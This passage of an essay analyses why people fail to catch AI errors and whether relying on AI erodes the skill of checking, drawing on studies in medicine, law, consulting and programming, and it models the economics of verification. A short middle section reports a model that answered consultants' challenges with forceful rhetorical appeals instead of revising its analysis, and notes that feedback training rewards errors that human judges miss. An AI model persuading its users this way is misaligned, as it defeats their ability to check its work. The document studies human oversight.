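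One explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes. In signal detection theory, this means that they raise their threshold. If the reviewer in the earlier example became reluctant enough to flag only 2 of the 100 correct answers instead of 10, she would catch about 30 of the wrong ones instead of 60. Her d′ would stay the same, so she would miss more errors without having lost any skill.

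Another explanation is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. Reviewers whose minds wander need a way to stay attentive, which is a different remedy from giving reviewers with a high threshold a reason to object more often.

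These experiments used images, so the size of the effect may differ for tasks like reading a legal memo. But the best models now make the kind of rare errors that would produce it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which clinical summaries written by language models contained hallucinations in 1.47 percent of cases and omissions in 3.45 percent. It argues that such errors are too rare to attract attention individually but add up when a hospital produces many summaries.

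### The effort of checking

People also skip checks that seem like too much work for the likely benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI's help. On harder mazes, explanations of the AI's answer made people less likely to accept a wrong one, because using the explanation took less effort than solving the maze alone. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. Offering a larger bonus for correct solutions made people rely on the AI more carefully.

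Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". That fits the finding in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. It fits Skitka's experiment less well, since looking at a gauge takes almost no effort, but the students were also busy with the joystick, and even an easy check takes attention from other work.

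A person can also choose an easy check that can't reveal the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A programmer who makes the effort to run the usual tests and sees them pass may feel that she has verified the code.

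### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

An explanation helps only if people use it to check the answer, and it can also persuade them to accept a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

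Language models may be especially persuasive because developers train them partly on human feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this rewards research output for appearing correct to human judges. The errors that remain will tend to be ones that human judges don't notice. Fluent wording itself may also worsen automation bias, but this is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

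Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

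In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model's answer, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They had already answered the question correctly, so lack of skill can't explain the change.

However, the physicians' impression of the sources may not be what changed their minds. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing could have read its sources more generously, and the misleading sources may have come with the harder questions. The study also used Llama-4 Scout, an open model far from the strongest available. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about the common advice to check an AI's sources, because these physicians did look at the sources and many still ended up with the wrong answer.

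### Consultants and physicians with a wrong model

The clearest evidence that professionals miss errors they could catch comes from experiments that randomly assign some of them to work without AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In one task, consultants recommended which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

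About 84 percent of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used GPT-4. Assignment was random, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. Some consultants who would have solved the problem alone therefore got it wrong when they used the model. Current models might well solve this problem, but the experiment is about what people do when a model is wrong.

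Questioning a language model does not reliably help people catch its errors. Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues studied BCG consultants who tried to validate a model's business advice. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study involved 244 consultants, and that when they challenged the model's analysis, its responses defended the analysis more forcefully, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, instead of revising it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the model also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm consultants into overriding their own judgment.

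The finding concerns people who check a model by arguing with it, so Lifshitz's statement to MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised" is too broad. A consultant who went back to the interview notes would have had evidence that the model's rhetoric couldn't change. A model that argues back looks like the opposite of a sycophantic one, but in both cases its agreement or disagreement in conversation is poor evidence about whether its answer is correct.

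Physicians have had similar trouble, even with training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, against 84.9 percent for physicians whose suggestions were all correct.

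The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be due to help from correct suggestions. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the no-advice baseline.

Physicians also miss errors when their only job is to review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which suggests that many physicians weren't comparing the drafts closely with the facts.

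### What people say about their own checking

Experiments like these are expensive, so much of what researchers know about checking at work comes from surveys. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks for which they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

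The survey is consistent with the idea that trust in a tool discourages checking, but can't establish that it does. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which call for little critical thinking anyway. Workers who like to think critically may also become more confident in themselves and more sceptical of AI. And a worker who feels she thought hard about an answer may still have missed its errors.

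People can't report the errors they missed, and they may misremember their checks. The pilots Mosier and colleagues tested were likely to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that weren't there. In a survey, they would have reported checking and finding supporting evidence.

Statements of intention have the same weakness. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee in general practice said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Three of the trainees interviewed admitted that they had once been at risk of being strongly influenced by a model's output, and some thought younger or less experienced physicians would be more susceptible. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of the general public, 70 percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and respondents reported checking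 its output, for example against other online sources. These answers show that people know they should check, but Skitka's students also knew that their aid could be wrong and still missed errors.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings that cite invented cases show that people sometimes fail to check AI output even when the stakes are real and checking only requires looking a case up.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI had made up. Willison (2025) reported 116 cases in May 2025, and the database listed 1,455 a year later. Vaquill, a legal technology company, reports that the count had reached 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

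The count doesn't measure how often people fail to check. It leaves out invented cases that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no errors. The count may also be growing because people use AI more and judges are paying closer attention. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, found that people representing themselves, not lawyers, account for most of the American cases. They may miss the errors because they don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

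Lawyers have less excuse for missing fabricated citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the court and the opposing lawyers challenged the citations, the two stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

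Lawyers are still filing AI-assisted briefs with errors after three years of publicity about the problem. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, writing that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina considered a lawyer's professional responsibility in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

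Judges miss invented cases too. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who filed the cases nor the trial court had noticed that they didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which the appeal court vacated. The lawyer and the judge may each have assumed that someone else had looked the cases up, which would resemble Skitka's finding that a second crew member did not reduce errors.

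### Does "always verify" fail because checking seldom pays?

Companies often put a reminder to check for errors below an AI's answers. One argument is that such reminders must fail, because people repeat what gets rewarded and someone who checks a good AI's answers almost never finds an error. In the financial test, the best model hallucinated in about one response in 110. At that rate, a reader who spent ten minutes checking each response would need about 18 hours to catch each hallucinated claim.

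Some evidence suggests that people miss errors partly because they rarely encounter them. In the life-support simulations that Manzey and colleagues describe, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for finding the rare target helped people detect it, but rarity had the stronger effect.

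But the argument doesn't explain why people neglect to check when errors are common. Skitka's aid was wrong about 12 events in 100, and students told they must verify its instructions still followed more than half of the wrong ones. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialized legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, so a lawyer who regularly checked their answers would soon have found a mistake. Checking can also be useful when it finds no error, since a lawyer who confirms that her cases exist avoids a fine.

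Vague advice may matter as much as the lack of reward. People told to "always verify" aren't told what to look at or what a mistake would look like. The only instruction that helped Skitka's students described the errors they were likely to make. In the survey of the public, people disliked general warnings about AI mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking results. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can do this in an afternoon, but it is only the easiest part of checking a brief.

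## Does reliance on AI weaken the ability to check it?

The verification paradox claims that after enough reliance on AI, people will miss errors even when they look for them. This goes further than saying that people neglect checks they could have done, as when a lawyer files a brief without looking up its cases. The claim depends on the third and fourth premises, that people gain and keep expertise through practice and that reliance on AI takes the practice away. To test these premises, researchers have to measure unaided performance, or how well people do without AI. Most studies of AI at work measure only what people produce with its help.

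### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes people by how far their skill in a field has formed. Someone in the "stock" state already has the skill and uses AI to apply it, while someone in the "formation" state is still acquiring it. One person can be in both states at once, since a senior engineer who picks up an unfamiliar programming library is a beginner with that library. Fan describes the effect of a period of AI use on a person's skill as

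ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is how well she performs without AI at the start and K₁ is how well she performs without it at the end.

ΔK is negative when a skill decays, but skill formation can suffer even when ΔK is positive. Suppose a trainee scores 20 on a test, works with AI for a year and then scores 45. If similar trainees who did the work themselves reach 70, relying on AI has left her 25 points behind. Her two scores alone show only that she improved, so a study of skill formation needs a comparison group.

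Fan's "stock–formation gap" is a gap in measurement. Records of millions of AI conversations show what users, mostly skilled workers, asked for and produced. Controlled experiments measure unaided performance, but mostly in students and novices, and rarely in more than about a thousand people. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. An employer has the same problem on a smaller scale, because staff can produce good work with AI even if they could no longer judge that work on their own.

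### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

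The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent) before AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Older and male patients have more adenomas, but the odds of finding one were still 31 percent lower after AI arrived in an analysis that adjusted for age and sex. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the team's conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in colonoscopies done without it.

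According to The Hospitalist, each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the team was surprised that detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. That pattern might be due to chance. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period may owe part of it to luck, and its rate will then tend to drop in the next period even if the doctors' skill hasn't changed.

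The study's main weakness is that it did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the season could explain the result. Unlike a checker's detection rate, the adenoma rate also counts colonoscopies of patients without adenomas. If more of the later patients had none, the rate would fall even if the doctors missed nothing. Gan and Gan add that the doctors may have made less effort, which is different from having lost a skill.

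Less effort or a change in habit seems at least as likely an explanation as skill decay. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, and the researchers themselves described a change in behaviour. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was helping them. Doctors who had become used to waiting for the AI's marker may have kept looking that way when the AI was switched off. Adenomas would go undetected in either case, but a doctor can probably correct a habit faster than she can rebuild a skill.

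Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, which may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Their patients in the last phase were older and differed in other ways, and after adjustment for this the doctors were no better than before they had AI, so they had no measurable learning from using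 it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the months in which their unaided rate fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing detectable from the AI while they had it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they largely ignored the AI, their skills are a poor test of what reliance does.

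The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. Its estimate for the experienced doctors is consistent with odds up to 24 percent lower after AI, or a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The evidence on trainees is even more limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. The colonoscopy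 research therefore contains one warning sign of decay, which may reflect a change in attention, and does not confirm that doctors lose the skill itself.

### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

The evidence on skill formation is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to Anthropic's own account of the experiment, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used Python at least weekly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request, and the other worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

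The engineers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67 percent. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower, not 17 percent lower as people often report. The gap equals 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 77 percent of the hand coders did better than the average AI user. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

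The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked the engineers to find and diagnose errors in code. These questions matter most for the paradox because reviewers of AI-written code have to do the same thing. Anthropic suggests that the engineers who coded by hand made more mistakes, including mistakes about the Trio concepts in the quiz, and had to work out how to fix them. The engineers who used the assistant made fewer mistakes and so got less of this practice. This is a hypothesis, but it describes the same mechanism as the fourth premise.

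A debugging question is still easier than a real review in one respect, because it usually signals that something is wrong, while a reviewer doesn't know whether the code contains an error. The quiz scores also don't measure how often the engineers would have rejected correct code, so we can't calculate d′ from them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

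| What the engineers did with the AI | Engineers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
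| Had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The engineers who left the debugging and verifying to the AI had the lowest scores and took the longest. Those who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions had the highest scores, although at first they worked much like the engineers who let it write everything. This suggests that people can learn from code they didn't write if they make the effort to understand it, but there were only two engineers in this group, so one good programmer could easily account for its high score.

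The table implies an average of about 69 percent for the 12 engineers in the top three rows, slightly more than the hand coders. This does not show that using AI did not lower their scores, because the engineers chose their own way of working, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The best half of the hand coders would also have scored above their group's average.

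Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. But the experiment measured what people remembered minutes after a short task, and it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up in a month. It does show that AI can affect skill formation in professionals as well as students, because these working programmers learned less about the new library when they had AI.

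### Other experiments with learners

Several larger experiments had average results consistent with Shen and Tamkin's. Fan describes trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which a total of 1,222 participants did tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants given AI did better while they had it, but afterwards they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it than people who had never had it. This would put the average AI user below about two-thirds of the comparison group. The harm was concentrated among participants who had asked the AI for solutions instead of hints.

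Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar with about a thousand high-school math students. Students with a standard chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems but then 17 percent worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more, with no detectable loss on the exam. Because the researchers chose which version each student got, this is better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's table that the way people use AI affects what they learn. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 students, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

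Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied a task that almost nobody had practised before. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles in which five clues fixed the order of six objects. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Those with help could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object at a time, and its answers were always correct. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

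All three groups got faster, but the group with cheap AI help improved least. Between the first and last phases, the group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help gained 1.66, and the group with cheap help gained 1.32. These differences are weak evidence, because the gap between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was only just significant on a lenient test, and all three groups were equally accurate in the last phase. However, the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group without AI.

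Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted how much they improved. How often people asked did not predict improvement, after accounting for initial ability and independent effort. Someone who works on a puzzle for two minutes before asking for one position gets practice that someone who asks at once does not. But the experiment varied only the price of help, so thinking first may not have caused the improvement, since people who persist may also learn quickly.

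The puzzle study also shows how assisted work can mislead a manager. Wu and colleagues used each person's performance in the middle phase to predict their performance in the last. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and slightly too low for everyone else.

### Years of practice on Codeforces

These experiments last hours or weeks, but the paradox is about what happens over years. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for a rating, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for behaviour that AI use would probably produce. A programmer who pastes in a generated solution will often solve a problem at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and seldom resubmit within half an hour of a failure. Quick resubmissions are a record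 of debugging, so a programmer who makes fewer may be getting less practice at finding errors.

Yao then compared this behaviour with how users' ratings changed after the release of ChatGPT. Users whose practice looked one standard deviation more AI-like gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. This held for ordinary users but not for those who had competed in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, two elite competitions that forbid AI. The link was strongest among users who began competing after the first AI coding tools appeared, and near zero among those who began before 2019.

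The pattern reversed at the ICPC finals. Among contestants who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved more problems. Yao suggests that some users let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise more effectively, and that only the second group gets through qualifying rounds without AI. But the result is based on 67 contestants, and team scores are weak evidence about any one member.

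Yao presents these findings as associations. The change in behaviour did not coincide with the release of ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. It was also largest on hard problems, where AI was least likely to supply a correct answer, so something other than AI may explain part of it. More of the elite contestants stopped practising and dropped out of the analysis, and under some assumptions about the missing users the difference between the two groups nearly disappears. A loss of 18 points in 300 is also small. But Codeforces ratings compare users with one another, so they can't be used to detect a loss that everybody shares.

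Yao uses skill "erosion" to mean slower growth in skill, and the study does not cover experts who forget what they knew. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) also studied learners over the long run, using 3.2 million interactions on a learning website. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results fell in supervised tests of what they had retained and rose in unsupervised ones. This is what one would expect if students were having AI do the practice and some of the tests.

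Learners can also lose practice because someone else relies on a machine. Yao cites Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which the expert surgeon controls the whole procedure. Trainees were needed less in the operating room, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Similarly, a law firm whose partners draft with AI may have less drafting to give its juniors, even if they want the practice. Experiments that give a chatbot to one person at a time can't measure this loss.

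### People who lost nothing, or say they didn't

The clearest evidence against the fourth premise is a 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 students. Students who had access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a supervised test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. This would put the average AI user above about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect is smaller than the losses Liu and colleagues or Shen and Tamkin found, but the supervision rules out the possibility that students were still using AI during the test.

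The gains went mainly to students who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The trials by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin found the same split, but in all three trials the participants chose how to use the AI. Fan therefore thinks the results may well depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but says nobody has established this. Some of the disagreement between trials may also be due to chance, since a review Fan cites found that only 21 percent of 56 studies had enough participants.

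Experienced workers have done well too. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), which Yao summarizes, senior lawyers who had worked with AI outperformed the comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either poor or good. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Yao also describes a call centre where workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they had it. Faster work isn't necessarily accurate, and some of the gain may have come from longer experience in the job, but there was no sign that they had become unable to work without the assistant.

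Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 said they had not lost any important skills. One said they had become worse only at less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. These self-assessments are weak evidence because it is hard for people to notice when they have lost a skill.

Another engineer rejected the worry about getting rusty, arguing that it assumes programming will one day go back to how it was before AI. Several colleagues compared the change to earlier ones. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, but most no longer understand how that works because higher-level programming languages do it for them.

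That is a good reason not to regret losing the skill of writing code unaided, but it doesn't settle whether people still need the skill of reviewing it. A language model's task is seldom as exactly defined as that of a calculator or a compiler, the software that translates a higher-level language into machine instructions. Even if nobody writes programs by hand anymore, somebody needs experience with code as long as the model's code contains errors that only an experienced reader would spot.

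A better argument for the optimists is that reviewing is practice. One Anthropic engineer estimated that more than 70 percent of their work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. If reviewing Claude's code maintains the ability to check it, the fourth premise is false for that skill. No experiment described here tests this directly. A senior engineer at the company was confident of knowing what a right answer should look like, but had learned that by programming "the hard way" and thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to learn it. Reviewing may therefore maintain the skill in experienced engineers without being enough to teach it to beginners.

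### Error detection before and after long use

None of these studies directly tests the paradox. That would require giving people a mix of correct and incorrect AI outputs before and after a long period of reliance, and comparing how well they told the two apart. Shen and Tamkin tested how well people found errors, but after only one short session. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors after months of exposure to AI, but on detecting adenomas rather than AI errors, and they could not count the adenomas that doctors missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill in clinicians. Gan and Gan, who looked at aviation as well as medicine, concluded that no evidence yet isolates how a change in practice affects later unaided detection.

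The rest of the evidence is relevant to checking only if people who can't do a task without AI are also worse at catching the AI's mistakes in it. That assumption is reasonable for open-ended work, where judging an answer takes most of the skill needed to produce it. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as beginners. The assumption is weaker where a checker can look something up or run a test.

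The evidence of harm is stronger for learners than for experts. Randomized trials in programming, mathematics and other subjects make a fairly strong case that learners learn less when they hand over the work, and the main exceptions are learners who used AI for explanations. For experts, the evidence that AI causes decay is one disputed observational study, while a Norwegian trial found no loss and senior lawyers improved in another trial. The study of pilots who navigated poorly after years of flying with automation is a reason not to dismiss the risk, though it had no earlier scores for comparison.

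A direct test would be feasible. Gan and Gan propose following workers over time, recording what they practise and repeatedly testing what they can detect. One reviewer's d′ is too noisy to reveal a slow decline, but a group's average can. If 50 reviewers who rely on AI and 50 who don't each judged 100 wrong and 100 correct answers at the start and end of a year, the comparison between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.07. A loss of 0.3 would then be detectable unless the reviewers varied greatly in how much they changed. The difficulty would be finding 50 people willing to work without AI for the year.

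## When is checking worth its cost, and what does a better tool change?

Even a reviewer who has kept all her skill shouldn't check everything. Checking takes time, and she wastes that time whenever the output is correct or she misses the error.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate, L the loss from an error that nobody catches and c the cost of a check. Using an output unchecked costs pL on average. Suppose for now that repairing a caught error is free and that the reviewer never flags a correct output. Checking then costs c, plus the loss from the errors she misses, which averages p(1 − d)L. Checking is cheaper than not checking when

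p × d × L > c.

Say an uncaught error costs $500 and a check costs $20. An expert who catches 80 percent of errors should check only when the error rate is above 5 percent, because 20 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.05. A novice who catches 20 percent should check only when the error rate is above 20 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, a check by the expert prevents $4 in losses on average and a check by the novice prevents $1, so neither should check. Some of the neglect that looks like automation bias may therefore be a reasonable use of time.

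The size of the loss matters as much as the error rate. At a 1 percent error rate, the expert's check is worth its cost if an uncaught error would cost more than $2,500. The New York lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented cases paid a $5,000 penalty, so checking would have been worthwhile even at that rate.

Cheap checks are also worth doing at much lower error rates than thorough ones. If looking up a citation costs $1 and catches 30 percent of the errors in a document, it pays for itself whenever the error rate is above about 0.7 percent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the cost of a check as rising with its depth. A quick check finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest takes recalculation, outside sources or a specialist. So for most outputs, the practical question is how deeply to check.

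The two simplifying assumptions, that redoing a task is free and that the expert never flags a correct output, make checking look more worthwhile than it is. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the worker redoes the task after catching an error. If that costs $100, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile for the expert rises from 5 to 6.25 percent. If she also flags 10 percent of correct outputs, and each false alarm costs another $100, it rises to about 9 percent. False alarms are worst when errors are rare. In 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 1 percent, she would flag 8 wrong ones and 99 correct ones.

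Some outputs can be worth checking even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking them all. Suppose 100 of those 1,000 outputs contain 8 of the 10 errors. Checking only these costs $2,000 and saves $3,200 on average, while checking all 1,000 costs $20,000 and saves $4,000 on average. This works only if the reviewer can tell in advance which outputs are risky, and a model's confident tone won't help her identify them.

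### Why reviewers may not check even when it pays

The rule applies to whoever bears the loss, who often isn't the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer's firm pays her a bonus for each correct output. Checking raises the chance that the output is correct by p × d, so she gains only if the bonus exceeds c / (p × d). For the expert, the bonus must exceed $250 per output when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, $2,500 at 1 percent and $25,000 at 0.1 percent.

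In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the problem affects every scheme that pays only for accuracy, including random spot checks. More complicated bonus formulas may slow the growth in pay, but they can't stop it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They find that a firm may rationally accept the AI's occasional failures or choose a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged.

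Yin and colleagues propose paying experts for catching seeded errors. If the firm plants an error in 5 percent of outputs and pays $500 for each one caught, a check earns the expert 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = $20 on average, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. This motivates the expert to check even when checking isn't worth the cost to the firm. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the firm would still spend an average of $20 per check to save $4.

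The model also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. But professional pilots who felt accountable checked their automation more often without any bonus, so professional pride probably motivates some checking in firms too.

### When the error rate jumps

The break-even rule counts only the error a check might catch today. It leaves out the practice the reviewer gets from checking, so the rule can be bad advice over a longer period.

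Suppose the AI has been wrong 1 percent of the time for years. The expert follows the rule and stops checking, and without practice her detection rate falls to the novice's 20 percent. Then the firm gives the AI a new kind of case, and its error rate jumps to 10 percent. If she still had her old skill, she should resume checking, since each check would save $40 and cost $20. Now each check would save only $10, so under the rule she still doesn't check. Over 1,000 outputs, all 100 errors get through instead of 20, and the firm is $20,000 worse off than if she had kept her skill.

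She may not know that the error rate has changed, because she won't find errors if she checks nothing. Checking a random sample would let her estimate p, which is a reason to check some outputs even when no single check is worth the effort on its own.

If the firm expects such a jump with a probability of 10 percent a year, keeping her in practice is worth up to 10 percent of $20,000, or $2,000 a year. Each check at the 1 percent error rate costs $16 more than it saves, so the firm could afford 125 of them a year. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether that many checks would keep her skill up, or whether experts lose as much skill as this example assumes.

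### A better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan study this trade-off in a mathematical model of an organization that checks work with both people and an automated checker, such as a program that scans code for security flaws. In the model, the checker sometimes stops working.

Their model measures each source of evidence by the square of d′. Since d′ is the distance between wrong and correct outputs in units of noise, combining independent evidence raises it. Four equally good measurements, for example, have half the noise of one when averaged, which doubles d′ and multiplies d′² by four. So for independent sources, the squares simply add up:

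total d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + automated checker.

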